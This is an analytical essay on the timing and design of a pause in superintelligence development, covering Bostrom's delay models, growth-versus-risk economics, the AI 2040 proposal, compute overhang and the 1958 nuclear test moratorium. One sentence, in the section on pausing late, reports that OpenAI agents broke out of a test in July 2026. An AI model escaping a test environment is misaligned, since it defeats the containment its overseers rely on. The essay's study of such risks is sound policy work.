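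The prospect that someone else will build the technology anyway can also shorten the best wait, but only if their launch would be riskier. Suppose that launching first would forestall a careless rival, whose launch would have a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the rival has a 1 per cent chance of launching in any year, the best wait in the table's first row falls from 46 years to about 18. If the rival's chance is 10 per cent a year, there is no reason to wait. A rival that was equally careful at every stage would make no difference, because its launch would be just as likely to succeed.

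The rule assumes that safety improves at a constant rate and that background risk never falls. If safety doesn't improve at all, the rule therefore implies launching immediately, however dangerous the technology is, because the background risk would destroy the world sooner or later. The rule also gives no value to the lives people lead while they wait, so it treats a disaster after a peaceful century as no better than a disaster tomorrow.

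### Future people or existing people?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Without one, people might settle other planets and flourish for billions of years, and losing a few of those years matters far less than losing them all. Suppose the future would last a billion equally good years. Delaying its start by one year loses a billionth of its value, while reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains a hundredth, so the reduction is worth a delay of up to ten million years.

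In the 2026 paper, Bostrom recommends much shorter delays, mainly because he counts only the interests of people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within a century if nothing changes, and Bostrom hopes superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Existing people have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching gives them more years on average when

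(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how many years the hoped-for medicine would add to people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, so it does not show that people should accept a 97 per cent risk when they could reduce it first.

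Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The table gives some of the delays that maximise existing people's remaining years of life.

| Reduction in risk per year of safety work | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
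| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these delays are shorter than ten years. Longer delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and hardly worthwhile if it is very slow.

This model does count the years that people live while they wait, but that makes little difference. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, the threshold becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*). With Bostrom's figures and safety progress *s* of 5 per cent, the threshold falls only from 33 to 32 per cent. Including ordinary deaths in the background risk matters much more, because it raises that risk to 2.5 per cent a year.

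The change of ethical standpoint can therefore explain most of the contrast with 2003. The first and last rows of the earlier table describe the same technology with the same safety progress. Somebody who wants humanity to survive, and puts the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1 per cent a year, should wait 46 years, while somebody who wants existing people to live as long as possible should not wait at all, even if the two agree about every fact.

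The best delay also depends on how much people discount future years of life. At 3 per cent a year, it rises from zero to 29 years for an AI with a 50 per cent initial risk and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. People who are old or seriously ill have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

Bostrom's figures also exaggerate the harm of a short delay. He assumes that people have the same chance of dying every year, which must be 2.5 per cent for them to live another 40 years on average. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With this lower rate, the simple rule gives a wait of eight or nine years in the last row of the earlier table, instead of no wait. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate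 would rise as today's population aged.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for years and counts Bostrom among his main influences, objects to the whole approach of Bostrom's paper. He argues that Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to make them central to the ethics of existential risk. He also argues that Bostrom considers people's well-being but largely ignores what they want. Many people care about their descendants and would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. Finally, Bostrom does not discuss consent, whereas Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

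Bostrom says that he leaves the question of future people to later work, and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which half of the question to publish first. That is a fair complaint about how policymakers might use the paper, but it does not show that the calculations are wrong.

The criticism about preferences is more damaging, because the paper is supposed to be about what is good for existing people. Bostrom does consider people who value a second century of life less than the first, and finds that this lengthens the best delays without greatly changing the overall pattern. He also considers people's concern for others, but only those alive now. His models leave out the interest of someone who would give up years of life so that humanity continues.

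The demand for consent can also be made against delay, which affects people who have not agreed to it. A dying patient might reasonably object if a majority voted to postpone a cure. But many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an existing one, and on that view the builders need consent more than the people who ask them to wait.

### Why pause late?

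Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers are able to build superintelligence but before they fully deploy it. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and some of their work may not apply to superintelligence. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress on safety that slows as they solve the easier problems.

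In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year during the five years before the system exists, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year. The first five years of work cut the risk by less than a quarter, while the 1.3 years after the system exists cut it almost in half. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for those 1.3 years. Under Bostrom's model, developers should also skip the first five years if they can. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sums up the advice to build the system quickly and then pause.

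These rates are assumptions, so the model shows only that a late pause is better if safety research speeds up a great deal at the end. A late pause also requires developers to recognise the right moment. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the 18-month period, so a pause only a few weeks late could miss much of it.

An unreleased system can also be dangerous. Developers would have to keep a very capable AI secure while they studied it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Competition also makes pausing harder, since companies may be least willing to stop when they are closest to success. A lead of a few months is shorter than most of the pauses Bostrom recommends.

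If people pause early, before there is much danger to study, they may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. But they can also use an early pause to set up inspections and agreements, which they may not have time to do later. Bostrom's model leaves out this benefit because safety work is the only thing in it that reduces the risk.

### Can faster growth be safer?

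Slowing technology in general is different from delaying one dangerous product, because the world already has dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up every sector equally can reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while.

One argument for faster progress is that it shortens the time people spend at each level of technology. Suppose a society faces a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until it develops good defences. If that takes a hundred years, the total risk is 39 per cent. If the society progresses twice as fast and takes fifty years, the total risk is 22 per cent. Even if faster progress raised the yearly risk by half, the total would still be lower than on the slower path.

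The other reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. As people's incomes rise, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. In an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster growth made each year riskier but brought forward the time when society was rich enough to spend heavily on safety, so there were fewer risky years. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

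This is a good objection to stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one to delaying AI. Speeding up AI alone could shorten the time people have to develop defences, as in the example of the weapon that arrives five years before the defence. The objection also works best for dangers that build up over time. If each advance brings its own danger, advancing faster does not remove that danger and may make it worse.

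Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, studies how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. In a simple version, people should stop once the growth rate no longer exceeds the yearly risk times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For example, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent yearly risk, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption a year, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. It becomes less so as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth.

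How soon people in Jones's model should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, they should stop after 40 years, having run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4 per cent. Economists disagree about which assumption is more accurate. As Bostrom notes, people in the model should tolerate much more risk if the AI also helps them live longer.

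Other versions are less favourable to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a case in which the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption. In that case, if extra consumption loses its value faster than in the 40-year example, a planner would tolerate very little risk, however fast the economy grew.

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to allow a pause for safety work. Houlden later found an error in the code used to calculate the best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases. These models help show which assumptions matter, but their recommended dates are not precise.

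### A plan to wait until 2040

*AI 2040*, a detailed proposal published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a future in which American and Chinese leaders agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare that he wants to solve five problems, in order of priority: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons. He told Axios in *First look* that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve such problems.

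Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the delay would work. The two countries would move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that both could inspect. They would then let AI improve at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when it would be about as capable as the best human experts, and hold it there. For the next several years, huge numbers of these AIs would work on alignment under close guard. Like Bostrom, the group wants to do much of the safety work late, with help from very capable AI, but it wants a far longer pause than is optimal in most of his models.

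Alexander gives four reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two:

- The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have.
- The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country might need a little over a decade to build a dangerous AI with the rest.
- Better chips and methods would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AI, which would make any agreement very hard to enforce.
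- The danger from AI would fall as alignment improved, while the danger from wars and pandemics grew, until it was riskier to wait than to go ahead.

The last reason is the timing rule stated in words. The others are reasons to expect that somebody careless will eventually get the technology, and that prospect also shortens the optimal delay.

Even an agreement that collapsed early could be useful. If a ten-year agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting its full term, and on average it would provide nearly eight years of delay. The value of those years would depend on what people did with them, and on whether a collapse set off a more dangerous race than the one the agreement had stopped.

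Getting the agreement may be harder. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China, since he thinks strict domestic rules would make a deal more likely. He also expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes, which would leave less time to negotiate.

Semafor reports that supporters of rapid AI development have criticised the plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But the case for a delay does not depend on that idea, since a 20 per cent risk was enough to justify a wait of 46 years in the timing rule's first example.

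How much people would lose from the delay depends heavily on how useful AI would be in the meantime. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, and AI cures various diseases long before 2040. If that happened, people would lose much less. Bostrom's own models support this. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds before superintelligence arrived, the best pause with a 50 per cent initial risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. But if the weaker AIs produced few cures and people went on dying at today's rate, about 620 million would die during the ten years, and nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could have saved.

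## Does a pause make later progress faster and more dangerous?

The case for delaying a dangerous technology usually assumes that it will arrive later but no more suddenly. Opponents of a pause on AI often reject that assumption. They argue that a pause creates an overhang, a gap between what companies have built and what they could build with inputs that kept improving, and that companies will rush to close it once the pause ends. The argument has five steps:

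1. A government or an agreement stops companies from training more capable models.
2. Meanwhile, manufacturers go on making better chips, and researchers may go on finding more efficient methods.
3. The pause ends.
4. Companies use all these improvements at once, and capability jumps towards the level it would have reached without the pause.
5. Safety researchers and the public have less time to adapt to each level of capability than steady progress would have given them.

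Even if all five steps are right, AI will be no more capable on any given date than it would have been without the pause. The worry is that people may have only a few months to get used to progress that would otherwise have taken five years.

The idea predates the debate about pauses. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg pointed out that if chips become cheap long before anyone writes the right software, the first human-level AI could run in enormous numbers almost immediately. More recently, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argued that a moratorium on large training runs directly increases the overhang.

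### An argument for starting early

OpenAI used the worry about overhang as a reason to develop AI soon. In OpenAI's February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to AI smarter than humans would be better than a sudden one. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for such AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought arriving soon made slow improvement more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang" (compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run their models).

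Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct the reasoning in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. If people can cope with an AI slightly smarter than they are, but perhaps not with a vastly smarter one, they want as much time as possible between the two. If researchers have already found most of the efficient methods by the time the first AI arrives, the only way to build the vastly smarter one is to buy many more chips, which takes time and attracts attention. If researchers have held back, the first AI might discover those methods itself and improve rapidly on the chips it already has.

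Alexander doubted that this justified hurrying. An early start gives up time now to gain time later, so it helps only if the later time is longer and companies use it for safety work. Alignment researchers also told him that they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models.

Some LessWrong readers made a different objection, that human-level AI might create a larger overhang if it arrived early. In 2023 companies could still train much larger models simply by spending more money, so they could have quickly scaled up human-level AI if it had arrived then.

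Altman's argument also depended on the supply of chips growing slowly. Yet in February 2024 Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one upmanship* cited a report that Altman wanted to raise up to $7 trillion to make more of them. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, calculated that even 1 per cent of this sum would nearly double the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed".

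OpenAI's later plans were smaller but still very large. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and that a private presentation in July raised the figure to $856 billion. The July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may be due to a change of definition.

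OpenAI could reply, correctly, that building more chips opens no gap if companies use them as soon as they arrive. In this respect, Lovely's charge that the plan would increase the overhang is too simple. But Altman said the reason to avoid an overhang was to give people time to adapt, and they also lose that time if many new chips make progress continuous but very fast. OpenAI's spending therefore makes the overhang argument a poor defence of its own haste, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

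### How large could an overhang be?

The size of an overhang depends mostly on what the pause stops. Suppose a pause lasts five years and the amount of computing a dollar buys is multiplied by 1.4 each year. By the end, a dollar buys 1.4^5, or about 5.4 times as much. If researchers also find better methods that cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, a dollar achieves (1.4 × 3)^5, or about 1,300 times as much. If chips and methods both stop improving, a dollar achieves no more than it did at the start.

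Current estimates are higher. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance companies get per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016, which is roughly the same annual rate if the chips are nine years apart.

How fast methods improve is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to that. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". The table shows the gain per dollar over a five-year pause.

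| What keeps improving | Chips 1.4-fold, methods 3-fold | Chips 1.49-fold, methods 3-fold | Chips 1.49-fold, methods 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 1,300 | 1,800 | 730,000 |
| Methods only | 243 | 243 | 100,000 |
| Chips only | 5.4 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model's capability does not rise in proportion to the effective computing used to train it. In early 2024 Alexander estimated that each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models cost about 30 times as much to train as the one before. On that rough scale, a 5.4-fold gain in effective computing corresponds to about half a generation, a 1,300-fold gain to a little over two, and a 730,000-fold gain to about four.

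The lower figures can be compared with an estimate from the think tank CNAS that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* would imply a gain of more than five billionfold over a five-year pause. That number is unreliable, because methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause. Researchers learn which methods work partly by training large models, which a pause would prevent.

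The table also leaves out total spending, which can matter more than price. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If companies kept buying chips at that pace through a five-year pause, they would end it with about 119 times as much computing capacity, even before counting better methods. Their capacity to run AI agents grew faster still, 4.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a company that finished a new model could run about 2,000 times as many copies as it can today. But investors probably would not pay for so many chips while nobody could train a better model.

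### Looking for precedents

If pauses generally lead to a burst of progress, there should be examples in the history of other technologies. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched for them in the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most recording a technology's cost and output over time. He also searched 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress. He looked through several hundred graphs for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. He then checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery.

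The nearest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. During the interruption, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and after 1958 private buyers could get them. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

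Even this is a weak precedent for AI. Record-breaking cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and hardly anything depends on how fast they go. If the record had mattered more, somebody would probably have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

On a graph, progress in fibre-optic cables looked even more like an overhang, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cable was useless until engineers had three improvements working together. American Prohibition was a true ban that ended completely, and brewing and distilling had continued abroad. Heninger found no reliable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so alcohol probably did not become dramatically cheaper.

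He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, for several possible reasons. The regulatory ratchet may keep some restrictions in place, and the investors and skilled staff needed to catch up quickly may have left. A pause can also slow the improvement of advanced chips, because AI companies are among the main customers and chip makers would have less reason to invest if orders fell. If annual improvement fell from 49 to 20 per cent, the gain over five years would fall from 7.3-fold to 2.5-fold. Jet engines, by contrast, improved without demand from makers of very fast cars, who buy almost none of them.

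Heninger also pointed out that people do not expect overhang in nuclear power. Advocates of looser regulation think it could make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, as they were in the 1960s. If costs instead fell to where the mid-1960s trend would have taken them by now, reactors would become about a million times cheaper. The example shows the risk of careless extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about AI because the trend came from only four years of data and nobody expected it to last.

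The search is less conclusive than the number of graphs suggests, because a graph can count for or against overhang only if something outside the technology halted progress and was later removed. Heninger found very few such cases. If there were five, and a third of all such pauses led to full catch-up, there would still be a 13 per cent chance that none of the five showed it. Many of the graphs also had no clear trend to return to. So the search shows that overhang is not a familiar pattern in the history of technology, but it does not show that overhang would be unlikely after a pause that left AI companies rich, fully staffed and supplied with better chips.

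### The nuclear test moratorium

Weapons designers kept working through one pause that Heninger does not discuss. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. Their laboratories kept their staff and budgets. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with almost no warning. On 30 October it exploded the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The largest Soviet test before the moratorium had been about 3 megatons.

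The number of tests jumped after the moratorium. The Soviet Union carried out 34 in 1958, none in the next two years, 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. At the 1958 rate, it would have carried out 136 tests from 1959 to 1962. It actually carried out 138, so by this measure it made up for the tests it had missed. But 1958 is a high baseline because the laboratories had hurried to test before the moratorium. At the average rate of 1957 and 1958, the Soviet total would have been only 100. The United States carried out 106 tests from 1959 to 1962, far short of the 308 it would have reached at its own 1958 rate.

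A jump in capability is harder to show. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding stages and fuel, so the size of the largest explosion depends mainly on what a government wants. The Tsar Bomba weighed about 27 tonnes, which made it nearly useless as a weapon, and as tested it yielded a little under 2 megatons per tonne. The American B41, in service since 1960, had an estimated yield of about 5 megatons per tonne. The Soviet team finished the Tsar Bomba in about four months, but could reuse a casing and an aircraft from an abandoned project of the mid-1950s.

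The other Soviet tests are better evidence of progress. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that some had tried out existing weapons, but that more than half had been for developing new ones, and that the Soviet Union had made substantial gains. Designers had probably worked out these advances during the moratorium but could not confirm them until it ended. There is no sign that these gains made Soviet weapons more advanced than they would have been with uninterrupted testing.

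The episode suggests that an overhang is more likely when a pause stops only one stage of the work. Nuclear designers had to stop testing, but they kept their salaries, their factories and their government's interest. An AI company that stopped training new models but kept its researchers and chips would be in a similar position. The moratorium also ended without a gradual return to testing, because one side prepared in secret and surprised the other.

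### Does catching up make the world worse off?

The Soviet case shows that some catch-up can occur. Some catch-up does not imply that progress returns fully to the old trend, or that the world is then worse off than it would have been without the pause.

How far AI would catch up after a pause depends on what limits its progress. *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, considers two simple possibilities. If capability follows from the chips and methods available at the time, a company returning from a pause would soon reach the level it would have reached anyway. If companies have to learn each step from the last, they would resume at the old rate and stay permanently behind. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. Training one model teaches a company how to train a model ten times larger, and each model also brings in revenue, attracts staff and speeds up research.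 A pause interrupts all of this, so full catch-up is unlikely.

The same uncertainty affects the argument that a company which pauses alone will lose its lead. If the company could catch up almost at once, it would lose little by pausing, but if it could not, there would be little overhang to fear. Opponents who make both objections to the same pause therefore have to assume a catch-up speed somewhere in between, which weakens both objections.

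Whether catch-up is harmful depends largely on when the pause happens. Suppose AI will become dangerous after ten more years of ordinary progress, and safety researchers learn most from the models of the last two years before that point. The chance of disaster starts at 50 per cent. Each year of safety work reduces it by 5 per cent of its current value while researchers have only weaker models, and by 25 per cent once they have the later ones. Safety work continues during a pause. The table compares several five-year pauses.

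| Pause | What happens afterwards | AI reaches the dangerous level in | Time with the most useful models | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Year 10 | 2 years | 19% |
| Years 2 to 7 | Immediate full catch-up | Year 10 | 2 years | 19% |
| Years 7 to 12 | Immediate full catch-up | Year 12 | None | 27% |
| Years 7 to 12 | Progress at twice the old rate | Year 13.5 | 1 year | 20% |
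| Years 7 to 12 | Progress at the old rate | Year 15 | 2 years | 14% |
| Years 9 to 14 | Immediate full catch-up | Year 14 | 6 years | 6% |

The early pause achieves nothing, because AI is back on trend before the important period begins. The pause from year 7 to year 12 is harmful if capability then jumps, because it stops just short of the most useful models and companies afterwards skip past them. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, the same pause reduces the danger. Although the late pause ends in an immediate jump, it is the most valuable because researchers spend five years of it with models close to the dangerous level.

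These numbers are invented, and the last row is too optimistic if researchers run out of useful things to learn from the same models. But the example supports Bostrom's preference for pausing late, and it shows that a pause can still have value even if progress fully catches up afterwards. The example also leaves out what else people do with the extra years. A government that did nothing would only be taken by surprise later, but one that passed laws and prepared defences might be better placed even after a jump.

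### Designing a pause to limit overhang

A ceiling on the size of training runs is the kind of pause most likely to create overhang, because chips and methods can keep improving under it. Stein-Perlman notes that other ways of slowing AI do not have this effect. A tax that makes computing more expensive, for example, slows companies' progress without building up unused capacity to train larger models.

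One remedy is to restrict chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful AI by limiting access to computing resources. Inspectors can count chips and visit factories far more easily than they can monitor ideas. But better methods account for most of the overhang in the earlier calculation. If chips stopped improving for five years while methods kept improving threefold a year, a dollar would still achieve 243 times as much after five years. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict research as well.

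Such restrictions have their own dangers. Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, along with the "strong control apparatus" that enforcing one might require, which could make the future more totalitarian. He describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, when nobody can control them any more. If chips improved by 49 per cent and methods improved threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $560,000 after five years and about $300 after ten. Those rates are unlikely to last that long, but even if they fell by half, enforcement would get harder every year.

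A pause could instead let companies keep using their chips for other things. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in response to the employees' petition of 2026, is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers with existing models. They could do no frontier training, though they might stockpile data for later, and their engineers would continue making models cheaper to run. The revenue would protect the industry from the collapse in investment that wolajacy feared. It would also pay for more chips and keep the researchers employed, leaving companies well equipped to catch up after the pause.

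The group therefore treats this pause as a stopgap. For the long term, it suggests requiring companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish. Officials would measure how capable the best models were and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Since AI would keep improving, everyone would not suddenly rush to use several years of accumulated inputs. However, auditors would need access to the companies much like employees have. Another drawback is that fixed shares provide most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak.

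An alternative in the same proposal would slow progress more as it becomes more dangerous. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would barely slow progress while models contribute little to the research, but would slow it substantially once they do most of it. However, auditors would have to decide which of a model's many tasks count as AI research.

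Governments can also lift a pause gradually. Stein-Perlman recommends deciding in advance what will follow a ceiling on training, such as safety tests for each large run or a steadily rising ceiling, instead of letting it expire on a fixed date. Setting the ceiling is again difficult because officials can measure computing power but not the quality of methods. If methods improve threefold a year, companies can train steadily better models under a fixed ceiling. To keep capabilities constant for five years, officials would have to lower the ceiling to 1/243 of its original value and detect much smaller training runs.

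Lifting a pause gradually can also take longer than the pause itself. Suppose chips and methods have opened an 1,800-fold gap in five years and keep improving about 4.5-fold a year. If governments then let effective computing grow tenfold a year, companies would take about nine years to close the gap, so the five-year pause would need about fourteen years of enforcement in total.
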